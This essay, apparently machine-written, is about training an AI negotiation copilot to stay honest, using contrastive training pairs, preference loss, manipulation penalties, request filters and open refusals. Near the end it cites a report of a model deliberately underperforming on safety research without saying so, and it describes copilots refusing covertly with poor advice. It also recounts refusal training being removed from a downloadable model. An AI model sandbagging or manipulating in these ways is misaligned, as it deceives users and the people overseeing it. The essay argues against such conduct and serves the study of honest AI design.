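The next step is to write pairs of conversations that differ in one relevant fact. In both, the truck's owner wants $11,000 and the buyer has offered $10,000. In one, the owner's notes record a $10,500 offer from someone else that morning, while in the other they record that nobody else has called. The copilot should suggest mentioning the other offer in the first conversation but not in the second.

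Without such pairs, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word "rival" appears if every example that mentions a rival buyer involves a lie. Other pairs could vary whether the seller's spouse really objects to a lower price, or whether the buyer still remembers what the price includes.

Researchers have used minimally different pairs to train and test language models since about 2020, but applying the technique to negotiation advice is a proposal. A model could write many of the pairs itself. Claude already uses the constitution to create training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

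#### Example answers

Each conversation then needs a good answer. If the seller wants to invent another buyer, the copilot could display, "No other buyer on record. Say similar trucks sell for $10,750." This declines to support the false claim, offers an honest argument instead, and takes only a few seconds to read. If there is another buyer, the answer could be "Mention this morning's $10,500 offer."

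The model can draft and revise these answers itself. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* describes how Claude critiques and revises its responses against written principles during training. Here, the model might invent a buyer in its first draft, recognize in its critique that the notes don't mention one, and cite market prices in its revision. The developer then uses supervised learning to make the model more likely to produce the words of the good answers.

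#### Comparing two answers

Developers can also train a model on two answers to the same request, one labelled better than the other. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* used a version of this method called Identity Preference Optimization. Suppose the better answer cites market prices and the worse one invents a rival. The odds are the probability that the model writes the better answer divided by the probability that it writes the worse one. For each pair, training tries to minimise:

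loss = (log(new odds / old odds) − 1 / (2τ))²

The developer chooses τ, and a smaller value sets a larger target change in the model's odds of giving the honest answer rather than the lie. If the model starts out four times as likely to write the lie, those odds are 0.25. With τ at 0.5, the target multiplies them by about 2.7, to 0.68, so the lie would still be more likely. With τ at 0.15, the target multiplies them by about 28, which would make the honest answer seven times as likely as the lie. A developer who sets τ too high can therefore label every pair correctly and still end up with a copilot that usually lies.

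The study's results suggest checking whether each training stage helps. Its 835 participants read texts on ten political issues. Training a model on examples of persuasive arguments increased its effect on their attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Adding preference optimisation increased the effect by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The researchers were trying to make a small model more persuasive, so preference optimisation might still work for teaching a model to be honest.

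### Putting a price on manipulation

In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and training favours those with high scores. It is also well established, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The question for a copilot is what to score. The 2019 seller's coach selected tactics only for their link with high prices. A simple alternative is:

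score = B − λM

B is the user's expected gain in dollars. M is a manipulation score from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty in dollars for a suggestion with an M of 1. Suppose the copilot is choosing between three suggestions to the truck seller, with these invented values:

| Suggestion | B | M | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 300 | Score at λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite market prices | $240 | 0 | 240 | 240 | **240** |
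| Befriend the lonely buyer | $400 | 0.4 | 360 | **280** | 200 |
| Invent a rival buyer | $500 | 0.9 | **410** | 230 | 50 |

The copilot's choice changes twice as λ rises. Inventing a rival brings in $100 more than befriending the buyer, but its manipulation score is 0.5 higher, so the copilot invents a rival only while λ is below 200 (100 / 0.5). Befriending the buyer brings in $160 more than citing market prices, but its manipulation score is 0.4 higher, so the copilot befriends the buyer when λ is between 200 and 400 (160 / 0.4). Above 400, it cites market prices.

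A penalty of 500 therefore works for this truck, but not for larger deals. For the company that could save $10,000 on parts by inventing a rival supplier, if an honest suggestion would save $4,000, the lie is worth an extra $6,000, and λ would have to exceed about 6,700 to prevent it. Measuring B as a percentage of the price would correct for the size of the deal. But with any fixed λ, the copilot will still suggest a lie if it is profitable enough.

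#### A fixed prohibition

The alternative is to rule out every suggestion whose manipulation score is above a limit, then choose the most profitable of the rest. With a limit of 0.5, the copilot would never invent a rival, whether the lie was worth $500 or $10,000. It would still befriend the lonely buyer, because a score of 0.4 is under the limit and carries no penalty. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would prevent that too, but might also exclude harmless small talk that a careless scorer had rated 0.35.

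Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but accept that rules make sense when mistakes are severe or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The second reason applies here, because a salesperson who knows that the copilot weighs the harm of a lie against the profit from it has an incentive to exaggerate what is at stake.

The best solution is probably to combine a fixed ban on false statements of fact, which are fairly easy to define, with a penalty for tactics such as strategic friendliness, which depend more on context. Setting λ wrong could then lead the copilot to make some unpleasant suggestions, but it wouldn't make lying acceptable in large deals.

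Both approaches depend on M being accurate. If another language model assigns the scores, the copilot may learn to write suggestions that this model scores incorrectly. For example, "I'd hate for you to miss out on it" might receive a low score because it only implies a rival. Developers would need people to check the borderline cases.

The score should penalise exploitative tactics rather than the buyer's losses, because legitimate tactics such as citing market prices also cost the buyer $240. If the buyer's losses counted as much as the seller's gains, every suggestion that only changed the price would score zero, and training would not reward the copilot for helping its user bargain.

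#### Testing on new cases

The final step is to test the model on cases it has never seen. If it was trained on truck sales, the tests should also include pay talks, supplier contracts and tactics that weren't in its training. The eight suggestions to the truck seller could be a starting point, as long as they don't appear in the training data.

The tests should score conversations in pairs, one with another buyer and one without, and count a pair as correct only if the copilot handles both correctly. A copilot that always refuses to mention another buyer gets half the individual conversations right but no pairs, which shows that it has learned to refuse but not to tell the two situations apart.

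Passing a test doesn't guarantee a low failure rate in use. If a copilot makes no exploitative suggestions in 300 independent cases, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a copilot handling 10,000 similar calls a day would fail in about 100 of them.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, because success depends on how a person responds. For a copilot, a full test would need a user who decides whether to follow the suggestion and a counterpart who hears what the user says.

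### When most alarms are false

A company might add a filter that checks each request before the copilot answers. Suppose 2% of requests are exploitative, and the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 requests, 200 are exploitative, and the filter catches 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 legitimate requests, so only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are correct. Legitimate requests are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

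Reducing false alarms would improve the filter's accuracy more than catching more exploitative requests, which would barely help. If the filter wrongly flagged 2.5% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, about 42% of its flags would be right. For more than half to be right, it would have to wrongly flag less than about 1.8% of legitimate requests. If it caught all 200 exploitative requests but still wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones, only 29% of its flags would be right.

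The filter can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If each exploitative request it stops would have cost a counterpart $500, it prevents $90,000 in losses. If each false alarm costs an honest user $50, the total cost is $24,500. Assuming a dollar matters equally to both groups, the filter would do more harm than good if false alarms cost more than about $184 each.

They could easily cost that much. Suppose a seller has a real rival offer and would gain $500 by mentioning it. If the filter replaces that suggestion with the one about market prices, the seller gains only $240, which is $260 less. A filter that mostly made this mistake would cost honest users $127,400. The pairs with a real rival offer are therefore as important as the pairs without one.

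### Claims the copilot can't check

So far, the owner's notes have been accurate, but a seller can tell the copilot that someone else has offered $10,500. The model usually cannot check whether this is true.

Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Suppose 1,000 sellers say they have another offer and want help mentioning it, and 700 are telling the truth. Refusing would deny legitimate help to those 700 and do little to stop the other 300, who have already thought of the lie and can tell it without help. The copilot should therefore help, and much of the responsibility for any lie shifts to the seller who gave it false information.

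The answer is different if none of the 1,000 sellers has mentioned another buyer. A copilot that suggests saying "someone else is coming at five" would give a lie to many people who might never have thought of it. Adding "if you have another buyer" wouldn't help much, because a seller under pressure could easily take it as a hint to invent one.

Before the call, the copilot could ask about other offers, known faults and the lowest acceptable price. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, but the copilot would ask these questions because it needs the answers to give good advice. A record of the answers would also make it harder for a seller to blame the software for a lie later.

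### When the user is the weaker party

A more serious objection is that honesty is easier from a strong position. A job applicant with no other offers may face an experienced personnel director. If inventing an offer would raise the applicant's pay by $3,000 a year, a copilot that refuses to suggest it costs the applicant money they may need.

An exception allowing weaker users to lie would be hard to apply. The copilot receives mostly one side's account, and nearly everyone can describe themselves as the weaker party. A car dealer having a bad month may feel weak compared with a wealthy customer. The exception would probably benefit confident users who know what to tell the copilot, including some powerful ones.

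The copilot can still help the applicant a lot while staying honest. It can suggest asking about the budget for the job, or negotiating the start date and holiday as well as the salary. If the director asks about other offers, it can suggest "I'd prefer to talk about what this job is worth." This keeps the applicant's weak position private without lying. It is also safer than inventing a rival offer, because the employer may ask for written proof and withdraw its own offer if there is none.

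The proposed rule would also restrict strong users more often than weak ones. A ban on exploiting confusion or exhaustion seldom affects an employee negotiating with an experienced director, but it matters much more to a company whose copilot handles thousands of calls with tired or elderly customers.

### Deciding in half a second

A live copilot must respond too quickly for a lengthy check of whether a tactic is fair. Othello's sales coach, for example, displays suggestions in under half a second, which leaves little time for a second model to review them.

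Training the copilot's own model adds no delay during the call, which is a reason not to rely only on a filter. The company can also do some of the work before the call by using the user's notes to establish which claims are true and having the copilot prepare honest replies to likely objections. During the call, the copilot could immediately display any suggestion based on those notes and hold back new factual claims until a slower check has finished.

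Some good suggestions would then arrive too late to use. That is usually a small loss, because the user can still speak without help, whereas a false claim is hard to take back once the counterpart has heard it.

### Other models will comply

A seller whose copilot refuses to lie can switch to one that doesn't, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* shows that such a copilot may be easy to create. An altered Llama model kept refusing to make texts more persuasive until the researchers trained it on texts from conspiracy websites. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download models of this kind. Companies that train their own copilots also don't have to follow Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules.

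Refusal training still matters because most users don't retrain models. Salespeople normally use whatever software their employer has bought, and many would never ask it for a lie. The main danger for them is that the software will suggest one unprompted, which a well-trained model wouldn't do. An employer that deliberately chose a copilot without such limits would also find it harder to claim ignorance if a customer sued.

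But competition could make the developers less willing to train models to refuse. In the example above, the invented rival earns the seller $260 more per truck than the honest suggestion, so a dishonest copilot could look like the better product. Training can't remove that incentive. Regulators could reduce it by acting against companies that sell copilots designed to deceive, although their powers to do so are currently limited.

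### Why the refusal should be open

A model can also refuse covertly by deliberately giving poor advice. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

A copilot that did this would be very hard to detect. If a seller asks for help with an invented rival and the copilot replies with a weak line about the truck's colour, the seller may think this is the best advice available. The seller could then lose money on an honest deal. The company would also have trouble finding its false alarms, because none of the 490 users with legitimate requests would know that the copilot had refused them.

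Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It can decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it shouldn't pretend to be doing its best while holding back. If a seller asks a copilot for a line about a rival buyer who doesn't exist, theaide can reply "No other buyer on record" and leave it there. If nobody has asked for a lie, the copilot can suggest something honest without listing the tactics it has rejected.

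The scoring formula doesn't encourage this openness, because B and M don't measure whether the copilot admits to refusing. Developers who penalise manipulation should therefore also penalise hidden refusals and check for them by comparing the quality of advice on similar requests.

A refusal can also reveal too much. If a copilot displays "I won't use the buyer's loneliness," the seller learns that the buyer is lonely and can exploit this without further help. The copilot could instead say "I can't help with that approach. Try market prices." It would be just as honest about refusing, and the buyer's weakness would stay private.
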